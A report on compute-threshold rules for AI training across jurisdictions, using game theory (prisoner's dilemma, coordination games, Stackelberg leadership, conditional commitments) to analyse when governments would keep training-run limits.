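# International coordination on AI compute rules through side payments and sequential commitments

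## Compute rules and the problem of setting them across borders

A compute rule is a law that applies to AI developers based on how much computation they use to train a model. Several governments have adopted such rules since 2023. Most of these rules require developers to disclose information about very large models to an authority or the public. Some treaty proposals go further and would ban the largest training runs. Each government writes its rules for its own territory or market, but AI companies and their models operate across borders, so the benefit a government gets from its rule depends partly on what other governments do.

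International coordination on compute rules means trying to get several governments to adopt compatible rules. Two tools for this are side payments, in which one government gives another something of value for adopting a rule, and sequential commitments, in which one government binds itself first and the others choose knowing what it has committed to. The European Union has a compute rule and several US states have passed one, so this report uses "jurisdiction" to mean any country, union of countries or sub-national government that can set binding compute rules.

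### What a threshold measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is then the car's speed, a property of the hardware. The two are easy to confuse, and some proposals regulate both. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^20 FLOP/s reaches a total of 10^25 FLOP in a little over a day and 10^26 FLOP in just under twelve days.

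A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a limit applies. Governments worry about dangerous capability, but nobody can test a model for that before it exists, so they use compute as a proxy. Pistillo and colleagues point out that compute tracks performance fairly well, despite occasional surprising leaps, and that a developer can estimate it before a run starts and an authority can check it afterwards. A threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford runs of this size. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that a large run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can also refuse to supply chips, and only a handful of companies make the best ones, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely.

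Compute is a rough proxy for risk. Risk rises gradually, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, but a threshold sets a sharp cutoff. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a capable model can fall below an old threshold. Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models above it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Developers can also get more out of a model by using more compute for inference, when the trained model answers questions or carries out tasks. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

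For these reasons, Pistillo and colleagues want the threshold to be a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and they want a procedure for updating it. An international agreement would need such a procedure too, and its parties could find it as hard to agree on who may change the threshold as on where to set it.

### The rules today

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. This year's amendments to the AI Act left that figure unchanged, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and it can change the threshold by delegated act, which it adopts itself without a new law. A wider class of general-purpose models has lighter duties, and the Commission uses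 10^23 FLOP as a marker for that class, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

Providers have been under these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). It can now impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million and restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August.

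In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Congress has not replaced it. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would cover developers that train models above the same threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill's sponsors are rewriting it so that it would not override stricter state laws.

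Meanwhile, states have passed their own laws. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its 10^26 compute threshold counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. New York's RAISE Act counts compute in the same way. Its final version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets different requirements by developer size. All developers above the threshold must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Among them, those with revenue above $500 million must meet considerably more requirements.

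| Rule | Threshold (training compute) | Main duties above it | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate and test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it against theft | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Report to the federal government | In effect 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 |
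| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework (large developers), report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each model, report critical incidents within 72 hours; large developers also publish a safety framework and send the state regular risk summaries | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

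Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also ties safety duties to training compute but leaves the threshold to a presidential decree.

### Reporting a run and forbidding one

A reporting rule is a duty to tell a government about a training run, a model or a computing cluster above a threshold. A training-run limit forbids runs above a threshold or allows them only under certain conditions. The American rules in the table are mostly reporting rules. The EU rule also requires providers to reduce the risks they find, and they can lose access to the market. But none of the four rules limits how much compute a developer may use.

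So far, compute ceilings have only been proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. Those four would prohibit training above 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be illegal under two of them and would need a licence or monitoring under the other two, which both start that kind of supervision at 10^25. Under the strictest proposal, supervision would start at 10^22, below the threshold at which the EU begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

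A reporting rule lets a developer go ahead with a training run, but it requires staff time and lawyers and creates some risk that commercial secrets leak. New York's law reduces that risk by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that the burden will stay low because only a few companies can make runs at the frontier, and only once or twice a year. According to a statement in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, such companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so the cost of a compliance office looks small by comparison. A limit on compute prevents the developer from training the model at all. The developer gives up whatever it would have earned from the model, and loses more if a rival elsewhere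 trains an equivalent one.

The gap between a reporting rule and a limit is as wide for the state. To run a reporting rule, it needs an office that reads the filings, which are useful to it even if no other country collects any. Under a limit, it gives up tax revenue and perhaps an industrial lead or something of military value. It gets the full safety benefit only if comparable runs stop elsewhere too, and it has to find out whether they have. A country could gain far more by cheating on a limit than on a reporting rule, so a limit needs much stronger verification. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that companies that rent out computing power do part of this verification, since they already hold billing and usage records from which they could estimate the size of a customer's run. They note that governments otherwise often rely on what AI companies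 report about themselves.

This difference in cost is probably the main reason jurisdictions have adopted reporting rules without being paid to, while none has adopted a ceiling.

### How one jurisdiction's rule affects another

New York's AI statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It covers expert help from a model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. Any of these could happen outside the jurisdiction where the model was trained. A jurisdiction whose rule prevents such an incident bears the whole burden of the rule but gets only part of the benefit, while its neighbours get the rest without sharing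 the burden. Every government therefore has a stronger reason to want strict rules abroad than to adopt them at home.

The effect of shared risk depends on how seriously each government takes the danger, and governments differ widely on this. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU backs a proposal by Finland and Norway, with twenty other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety, while President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax". A government that holds his view would see almost no benefit in another country's restraint and would offer nothing in exchange for it.

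**Relocation.** If one jurisdiction tightens its rule, developers may train their models elsewhere. Heim and colleagues say the success of their own oversight scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI activity could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. If a rule only moves a training run abroad, the risk is roughly unchanged and another country gains the data centre.

But whether developers can avoid a rule by moving depends on how it is worded. The EU's duties attach to models that a provider places on the EU market, wherever they were trained, so a developer that wants European customers can't avoid those duties by moving its cluster. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* stresses that the location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether the law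 applies. Developers can escape a rule of this type only by leaving the market. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned in December that some services might leave where state requirements become too hard to meet. His warning should be discounted somewhat because he represents firms that want a single national standard, but a small jurisdiction would be unwise to ignore it.

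The market-based approach misses models that are never put on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not cover models still in research and development before they go on the market. A company could therefore train a very large model outside the EU, use it only internally, and have no obligations under the Act. A training-run limit has to apply where the chips are, because its purpose is to stop the run. This makes it far easier to avoid by relocating than a reporting rule tied to sales.

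**Competitive advantage.** Even if no training run moves abroad, a limit holds back the developers under it while others continue, and their governments lose ground too. Milder rules raise the same concern. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Some experts, including Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision, so competitiveness was not the only argument for it. But if two governments that already share a rule worry about how testing and reporting duties affect their companies, they would presumably worry much more about a ceiling.

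The effect can also favour cooperation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining the regulatory scheme, which would put countries that stay out at a disadvantage.

### The terms of the game

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and a small example is enough to introduce the parts of it that matter for compute rules. Two bakeries, Anna's and Ben's, stand on the same street. Each owner decides whether to open on Sundays, and both would like the day off. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to one player with everything counted: in this case the Sunday takings, the customers won or lost for the rest of the week, and the value of a free day. Suppose the payoffs per Sunday, in euros, are these, with Anna's first:

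| | Ben closes | Ben opens |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna closes** | 300, 300 | 100, 400 |
| **Anna opens** | 400, 100 | 200, 200 |

If Ben closes, Anna gets 400 by opening and 300 by closing. If Ben opens, she gets 200 by opening and 100 by closing. So she does better by opening either way, and by the same reasoning so does he. "Both open" is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. But each gets 200, when both would have got 300 if they had both closed. A prisoner's dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player does better by defecting (here, opening) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

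If few shoppers visit a street with a single open shop, a baker who opens alone might get 250 instead of 400. Anna still does better to open if Ben opens (200 against 100), but she now does better to close if he closes (300 against 250). There are two Nash equilibria, one with both shops open and one with both closed. This is a coordination game, in which each baker closes if they expect the other to. They need reassurance about each other, but neither is tempted to open while the other is closed.

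So far the two have chosen without seeing each other's decision. Suppose instead that Anna signs a lease that forbids Sunday trading, and Ben sees it before he decides. Anna is then the leader, the party that binds itself first, and Ben is the follower. In the coordination game, Ben closes too, because that is his best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, he opens, which gives him 400 and leaves her with 100.

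She could then offer him a side payment, which is anything of value that one party gives another in return for adopting or keeping a rule. Ben gains 100 by opening and Anna loses 200 when he does, so any payment between 100 and 200 for each Sunday he stays shut makes both of them better off than if he opened while she was bound by her lease. But Anna would still end up with less than the 200 she had when both shops opened. If she had instead promised to close only if Ben closed too, he would have earned 300 by closing and 200 by opening, so he would have closed without any payment, provided he believed her.

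The bakers' problem partly resembles that of two governments if "opening" means allowing large training runs and "closing" means limiting them. But governments, unlike the bakers, have to guess at their payoffs, and they disagree about the guesses. Governments also have a harder time telling whether the other is limiting training runs than the bakers do seeing whether the other is open.

Little published work models compute rules with both side payments and sequential commitments. Models of AI races, including one from RAND, cover rivals who choose how fast or how carefully to develop the technology. Economists have studied payments between states and the order in which states commit for decades, but in the context of pollution treaties. An analysis of compute rules has to combine these two bodies of work, and a theorem about emissions applies to training runs only where the payoffs have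 the same structure.

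## Working out the game when jurisdictions choose at the same time

Two governments deciding whether to limit training runs face the bakers' choice with much worse information. Often neither will have seen the other make a binding choice. Game theorists treat such choices as simultaneous, even when they fall months apart, because each side decides without knowing what the other has chosen. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two countries in this position for RAND, an American research organisation. Their basic model needs only four numbers, so it is a convenient way to check which game two governments are in before anyone drafts an agreement.

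### Four numbers and one test

The model is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. One of the two countries will develop it first. Each country picks a "baseline" or "accelerated" pace, and accelerating means putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, the gain from adopting a technology its rival invented.

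If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is below 0.5. And if either accelerates, both suffer an expected cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control over the system and conflict between great powers. In the basic model c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country's expected payoffs are then:

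| | Other country at baseline | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay at baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the other country stays at baseline. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing, so accelerating adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to the country's expected payoff and subtracts c.

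Now suppose the other country accelerates. Both will suffer c whatever happens. Accelerating too raises a country's chance from x back to 0.5, which is again worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and this time it adds no further harm. So a country always does better to accelerate when its rival does, however large the danger.

The remaining case, where the rival holds back, determines which game the countries are playing. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, a country does better by accelerating in this case too, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, a country prefers to hold back as long as its rival does, and the game is a coordination game.

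Abraham and colleagues model the pace of development and don't discuss compute thresholds. This report interprets "baseline" as keeping a training-run limit and "accelerated" as breaking it. In the model, somebody builds AGI even if both countries stay at baseline, so restraint makes the technology safer without depriving anyone of it. The interpretation therefore fits a licensing scheme that allows large runs under conditions, but not a ban that keeps AGI from being built.

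### The same limit under two levels of danger

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. If both countries keep the limit, each expects half of 100 plus half of 20, or 60. A country that breaks it alone wins 70% of the time, which is worth 76 before the danger is counted, and the keeper's 30% chance is worth 44. Subtracting c wherever somebody breaks the limit gives:

| | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
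| **Both keep the limit** | 60 each | 60 each |
| **One breaks it** | 66 for the breaker, 34 for the keeper | 56 for the breaker, 24 for the keeper |
| **Both break it** | 50 each | 40 each |

The left-hand side of the test is 0.2 × 80, or 16. With c at 10, a country facing a keeper gets 66 by breaking and 60 by keeping. Facing a breaker, it gets 50 by breaking and 34 by keeping. Both countries therefore break and get 50 each, when they would have got 60 each by keeping. With c at 20, breaking against a keeper brings only 56, less than the 60 from keeping, so neither country wants to break if the other keeps. But each still prefers to break if the other does (40 against 24), so mutual breaking is also an equilibrium.

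Abraham and colleagues describe mutual restraint in the coordination game as being as stable as mutual acceleration. This is true if each country is sure what the other will do. Otherwise, a country that thinks its rival will keep the limit with probability q should keep it too only if q is at least 16/c. That threshold is 80% when c is 20 and 50% when c is 32. Mutual restraint can therefore be an equilibrium and still collapse because of fairly ordinary mistrust.

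The example also assumes that a country can still win the prize under the limit. Suppose instead that keeping the limit meant nobody built AGI, and that both countries valued such a world at 20. A country that broke the limit alone would then be certain to win, and it would gain from breaking the limit unless c exceeded 80. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, starts from this harder case, with a payoff of zero if nobody builds. It argues that the game still becomes a coordination game once catastrophe is likely enough or bad enough.

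### When the choice comes round again

Governments can revise their policies, so a country that breaks a limit this year may face a rival that breaks it next year. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the fear of retaliation can keep both sides cooperating if they care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, neither side has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

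AGI is a special case because it could arrive in any round and its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore have the two countries choose a pace in each round. If AGI does not arrive in a round, which happens with probability p, each country collects an interim return on the AI it has so far: C if both stay at baseline, D if both accelerate, and F if it accelerates alone.

In one version each country picks a pace and sticks to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

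((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

The term in square brackets is the temptation from the one-shot game, which is 6 in the example with c = 10. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, p is 0.8 and the left-hand side is 1.5. Restraint holds if C exceeds F by more than 1.5.

This requirement is hard to meet for a training-run limit. A country that breaks the limit has bigger models to sell and use in the meantime, so F is probably larger than C. Repeating the game can then do harm. With c at 20, the one-shot game had a good equilibrium, but at the same p, an interim advantage of just over 1 per round for the lone breaker eliminates it.

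Restraint is easier to sustain when countries can react to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, and after that both accelerate permanently. Assume again that c is 10 and p is 0.8, and that interim returns are the same whatever either country does. A country that breaks the limit has a 20% chance that AGI arrives before its rival responds, which gives it 66. Otherwise both race from the next round on, which is worth 50. The average is 53.2, less than the 60 it would get by keeping the limit, so repeated play can sustain cooperation in a game that was a dilemma when played once. In this example, cooperation can last as long as the chance of AGI arriving before the rival reacts is below 62.5%.

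A "round" here is the time it takes to discover a breach and respond to it, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two AI firms that can change speed at any moment. In their model, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once capabilities get ahead of safety. If firms can't see each other's newest models until deployment, one can cheat and build a lead before the other notices. The firms can't sustain a safe pace at all when the risk of disaster is low, but they can when it is high, however long detection takes. At intermediate risk, they can do so only if detection is fast enough.

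Cooperation also depends on the interim returns, though. When p is close to 1, the RAND condition for the grim trigger reduces to C being larger than D: over a long wait, both countries must earn more while holding back together than while racing together. That could hold if racing mostly duplicates expensive data centres, but not if larger models simply earn more. In the example with c at 10 and p at 0.8, and with F equal to D, an advantage to racing of 1.7 per round is enough to undo cooperation. The prospects for cooperation are worse still in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND model of the United States and China. In that model, repetition strengthens the incentives to compete, and only adding cumulative shared risks makes cooperation possible.

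### Where two real governments differ from the model

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited to two countries that have identical payoffs, hold identical beliefs about the danger and move without seeing each other's choice. They note that having one country move first would make it a different game, as Anna's lease did for the bakers.

Symmetry is the easiest of these assumptions to relax. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that builds on the RAND model, lets one state lead and the other lag. Each state either pauses or races, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Depending on the parameter values, both states pause, both race, or either outcome is stable. A fourth possibility, which never arises between equal states, is that the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

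An example calculated from the paper's formulas assumes that the winner takes everything and that there is little uncertainty about who will win. Between equal states, a mutual pause becomes stable once each thinks a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If one state has a lead large enough to win 88% of the time when both choose the same policy, it will pause when this ratio is about 1.4, even against a rival that races. The state that is behind won't pause until the ratio reaches about 3.6. An analyst should therefore run the test separately for each country and expect the one that is behind to be harder to bring into a pause.

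Treating the cost c as fixed also assumes that a second country breaking the limit adds no danger. Conitzer (2026) shows in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this assumption can change the equilibria. He considers two parties who may each start a process in which AI systems design their own successors. A party that starts it gains 1 but causes expected damage of 1.5 to each party, including itself. If two such processes do twice the damage, each party should refrain whatever the other does. If the second adds no damage, because the technology is either safe or fatal whoever starts it, there are two equilibria, one in which both refrain and one in which both start. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies in between.

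The same happens in the running example if each country that breaks the limit adds its own 20 to the danger. If both break it, each gets 20, whereas a country that keeps it while the other breaks it gets 24. Keeping the limit is then better whatever the other country does, so neither needs to trust the other. If each breaker adds only 10, both breaking gives each country 40 and keeping alone gives 34, so the dilemma remains. The threshold is still 16, but the game above it is much easier. How much a second project adds to the danger therefore affects what to tell a reluctant government. If the main danger is accidents, theft or misuse, a second large project plausibly adds a good deal. If the main worry is that nobody knows how to control such a system, it adds less, and "they will do it anyway" becomes a better excuse for breaking the limit.

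### Why reporting rules are probably an easier game

A reporting rule barely slows a developer down. Suppose it lowers the reporting country's chance of winning to 0.49 when the other country has no such rule. The left-hand side of the test then falls from 16 to 0.8. The cost c also falls, because an unreported run may be safe, whereas a limit forbids runs that somebody thinks are dangerous. So reporting may not pass the test. If one country's failure to report costs both of them more than 0.8 in expectation, they are in a coordination game. If it costs less, they are still in a dilemma, but with very little at stake.

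The RAND model also leaves out the value of the filings to the government that collects them, which doesn't depend on what other countries do. A government that values the filings at more than 0.8 will adopt the rule whatever others do, so there is no strategic problem to solve. The figures are guesses, but 0.8 and 16 are far enough apart that fairly large errors wouldn't close the gap.

The jurisdictions still have to agree on a format. A company that sells in several jurisdictions would rather count compute one way and file one report, and a common format would let regulators compare the results. California and New York already set different deadlines for reporting a critical incident. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this kind of game with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Suppose a common format is worth 3 to the jurisdiction that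 designed it and 2 to the one that adopts it, while separate formats are worth 1 to each. Either common format is then an equilibrium, because once both jurisdictions use it, neither gains by leaving. They therefore need no inspectors to enforce the agreement, though they may argue for a long time about whose format to use.

This picture may be too optimistic. The French and German push for a higher EU threshold suggests that some governments don't regard these duties as trivial. Reports can also reveal how close a race is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) treats what states know about each other's capabilities as one factor in how dangerous a race becomes. Roussel and colleagues suspect that a moratorium is easier to sustain when neither side is sure who is ahead.

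On the other hand, reports shorten the time a breach stays hidden, and the grim trigger depends on quick detection. Reports that disclosed the size of a training run but little about the resulting model might expose breaches while giving rivals little information about who is ahead, though they would still give some, because compute tracks capability.

### When governments disagree about the danger

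The weakest point of the test is c, because nobody can measure it and it combines two separate judgements, how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to change the game if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. In the running example, where c has to exceed 16, a loss valued at 160 needs a probability above 10%, and a loss valued at 1,600 needs one above 1%. Two governments could accept the same forecast and still differ tenfold on c because they value the loss differently.

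Governments may also disagree about the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is more dangerous than its advocates believe and that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If leads are that short, B is closer to A. Raising B from 20 to 60 lowers the left-hand side of the test to 8, so even a c of 10 gives a coordination game. A government that finds talk of catastrophe far-fetched might still be open to this argument. But someone convinced that the first country to reach AGI will permanently dominate the other can put B at zero, and then c has to exceed 20 to give a coordination game.

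When beliefs differ, each government acts on its own estimate of c. Suppose one puts c at 30 and the other at 10. The less worried government breaks the limit whatever the other does. The more worried one expects this and, by its own estimate, gets 30 by breaking the limit too and 14 by complying, so both break it. The average estimate, 20, would be high enough to sustain the agreement, but the agreement fails because it depends on the less worried government's estimate.

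This weakens some confident claims that the dilemma is a misreading. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that states face a problem of trust, in which cooperation can be stable. That follows for governments that share their view of the danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) tries to quantify that stability. Under assumptions the paper presents as reasonable, including a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, a state would need three-to-one odds in favour of winning before defection looked rational. The paper sets aside cases where the consensus estimate of risk is low, since nobody would then seek an agreement, but the harder case is where there is no consensus on the risk.

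Governments also have to guess at each other's beliefs, and this can prevent an agreement that both of them want. A government that puts c at 20 needs to be 80% sure that its rival will keep to the limit. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the rival puts c at 10, it can be at most 75% sure, so it breaks the limit. Its rival may also have put c at 20 and broken the limit for the same reason. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied this problem for weapons in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. In their model, each of two players almost certainly prefers that neither arms, but there is a small chance that either is the kind that always arms. They show that under some conditions this small chance makes an arms race certain, but that talks beforehand can help if the chance is small enough.

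Governments would therefore have to establish what each of them believes about the danger, and make those beliefs credible to the others, before they argue about where to set the compute threshold. Joint testing of models and shared incident reports could bring their estimates closer together, but might not bring them close enough. A government that has seen the evidence and still puts c at 10 gains 6 by breaking a limit that the other side keeps, so it will still want to break the limit unless something else, such as a side payment, changes its payoffs.

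## Deciding who commits first, and to what

When two governments choose at the same time, each has to guess what the other will do. If one visibly binds itself first, the other no longer has to guess, and that alone can turn a failed agreement into a stable one. It can also leave the first government keeping a limit that its rival ignores. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described two competing firms, one of which announces how much it will sell before the other decides. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) point out in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* that the first firm must be unable to undo its announcement. A government that can quietly drop its published plan has not committed first in this sense.

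### Solving the running example backwards

Analysts usually solve a game played in order by backward induction. They start with the last choice, working out the follower's best reply to everything the leader might do, and then ask which resulting outcome the leader likes best. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues use this method in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation* to analyse countries that cut emissions ahead of others.

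In the running example with c at 20, if the leader has bound itself to the training-run limit, the follower gets 60 by keeping the limit and 56 by breaking it, so it keeps it. If the leader has broken the limit, the follower gets 24 by keeping it and 40 by breaking it, so it breaks it. The leader therefore gets 60 by binding itself and 40 by breaking the limit, so it binds itself. When the two chose simultaneously, each had to be 80% sure that the other would keep the limit before keeping it was worthwhile, but now the follower can read the leader's law before choosing.

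An announcement alone would probably not have the same effect. A leader that secretly meant to break the limit would still want the follower to keep it, because the leader would then get 56 instead of 40. It would therefore make the same announcement as an honest leader, and the follower would learn nothing from it.

With c at 10, the follower gets 60 if it keeps the limit alongside a committed leader and 66 if it breaks the limit, so it breaks the limit and leaves the leader with 34. A leader that foresees this will not bind itself, and both countries race and get 50 each. Committing first would hurt the leader here because it would be promising restraint to a rival that gains by exploiting it. Going first is not harmful in itself, since a leader can always commit to what it would have done in a Nash equilibrium, as Bošanský and colleagues note.

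### Making the promise conditional

The leader can instead commit to keeping the limit only if the follower does. If the follower breaks the limit, the leader will too, so the follower would get 50 rather than 66. Keeping the limit gives it 60, so it does that, and both get 60 even though the game was a prisoner's dilemma when they chose simultaneously.

This depends on how quickly the leader can respond. As with the grim trigger, the follower prefers to break the limit if the chance that AGI arrives before the leader reacts is above 62.5%.

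A conditional promise is also much safer when the leader is unsure whether its rival will cooperate. Suppose the leader puts c at 10 and expects a race worth 50 if it makes no promise. An unconditional promise brings it 60 if the follower cooperates and 34 if the follower doesn't, so the leader needs to be about 62% sure of cooperation. If the promise is conditional and there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives before the leader can respond to a betrayal, a betrayal leaves the leader with 46.8 on average, and it needs to be only about 24% sure.

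Harstad (2022) contrasts the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, where countries made their concessions conditional on one another, with the Paris Agreement, where each country sets its own emissions cuts unconditionally. He quotes an account in which the United States accepted a much stronger target at Kyoto than it had wanted. But the United States signed the protocol and never ratified it, so conditional bargaining raised its target without binding the country to meet it.

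The condition needs careful drafting. In *Norway's level of ambition and submission of its INDC to the UN*, the Norwegian Government promises to "conditionally undertake a commitment" to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2030. A similar promise about training runs would have to specify which jurisdictions must act and at what threshold. It would also need a deadline and somebody to decide whether the others had met the condition, because otherwise the government making the promise could always find a reason to say they had not.

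### Why the less worried government should go first

The order of moves matters most when governments disagree about the danger. In the earlier example, one government put c at 30 and the other put it at 10, and both broke the limit when they chose simultaneously. The table shows each government's payoff, calculated from its own estimate of the danger.

| Who commits first, and to what | Less worried (c = 10) | More worried (c = 30) |
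|---|---|---|
| Nobody commits | 50 | 30 |
| More worried one, unconditionally | 66 | 14 |
| More worried one, conditionally | 60 | 60 |
| Less worried one, unconditionally | 60 | 60 |

An unconditional promise is the worst move available to the more worried government, even though that government is the natural one to commit first. If the less worried government binds itself to the limit first, the more worried one will follow, because it gets 60 by keeping the limit and only 46 by breaking it. The less worried government gains 10 by giving up the option to break the limit, which it would otherwise have used.

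This advice is awkward because a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated won't see itself as the obvious one to commit to a limit first, and its domestic critics will ask why it is restricting itself. But it can go first without changing its mind about the danger, as long as it believes its rival is worried enough to follow. If it won't go first, the more worried government's best alternative is the conditional promise, which gives the less worried government the same choice.

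### What makes a commitment believable

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the classic account of how a party can gain by giving up its own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to expect a retreat. A commitment kept secret from the other side doesn't have this effect.

In the running example, the penalty for breaking a promise doesn't have to be very large. With c at 10, a government gains 6 by breaking the limit while the other keeps it, so any penalty above 6 is enough to deter it. Governments can raise this penalty in several ways.

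A statute is a stronger commitment than an executive order. The next president can quickly revoke an order, as President Trump did with the one that set President Biden's reporting threshold, while repealing a statute usually takes more time and a public vote. A statute can also fix some parts of a rule more firmly than others. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law, so the Act commits the EU more firmly to having duties for large models than to the threshold at which those duties begin.

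**Treaties.** A treaty makes a commitment harder to reverse, because reversing it would anger other governments. States can still leave. *Global impact of national climate policy in the Nordic countries* (Greaker, Golombek and Hoel, 2018) mentions the United States leaving the Paris Agreement. A long notice period would give the other parties time to respond before the limit stops applying.

Bošanský and colleagues count opening a shop as a form of commitment because the firm can't recover the money it spent. For a reporting rule, the sunk costs are staff and filing systems. Once a government and its companies have paid for these, scrapping the rule saves little. A training-run limit needs something harder to reverse. For example, a government could refuse to connect very large clusters to the grid, and a successor that changed its mind would have to wait for power lines to be built.

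**Automatic triggers.** A conditional commitment contains a promise to keep the limit and a threat to drop it, and the follower has to believe both. With a fixed c, the threat is easy to believe, because a country always does better to break the limit once its rival has. But suppose the leader thinks every country that breaks the limit adds its own 30 to the danger. If the follower breaks the limit, the leader gets 14 by keeping it and 0 by breaking it too. The follower can work this out, so it won't believe that a leader this worried about the danger would carry out the threat.

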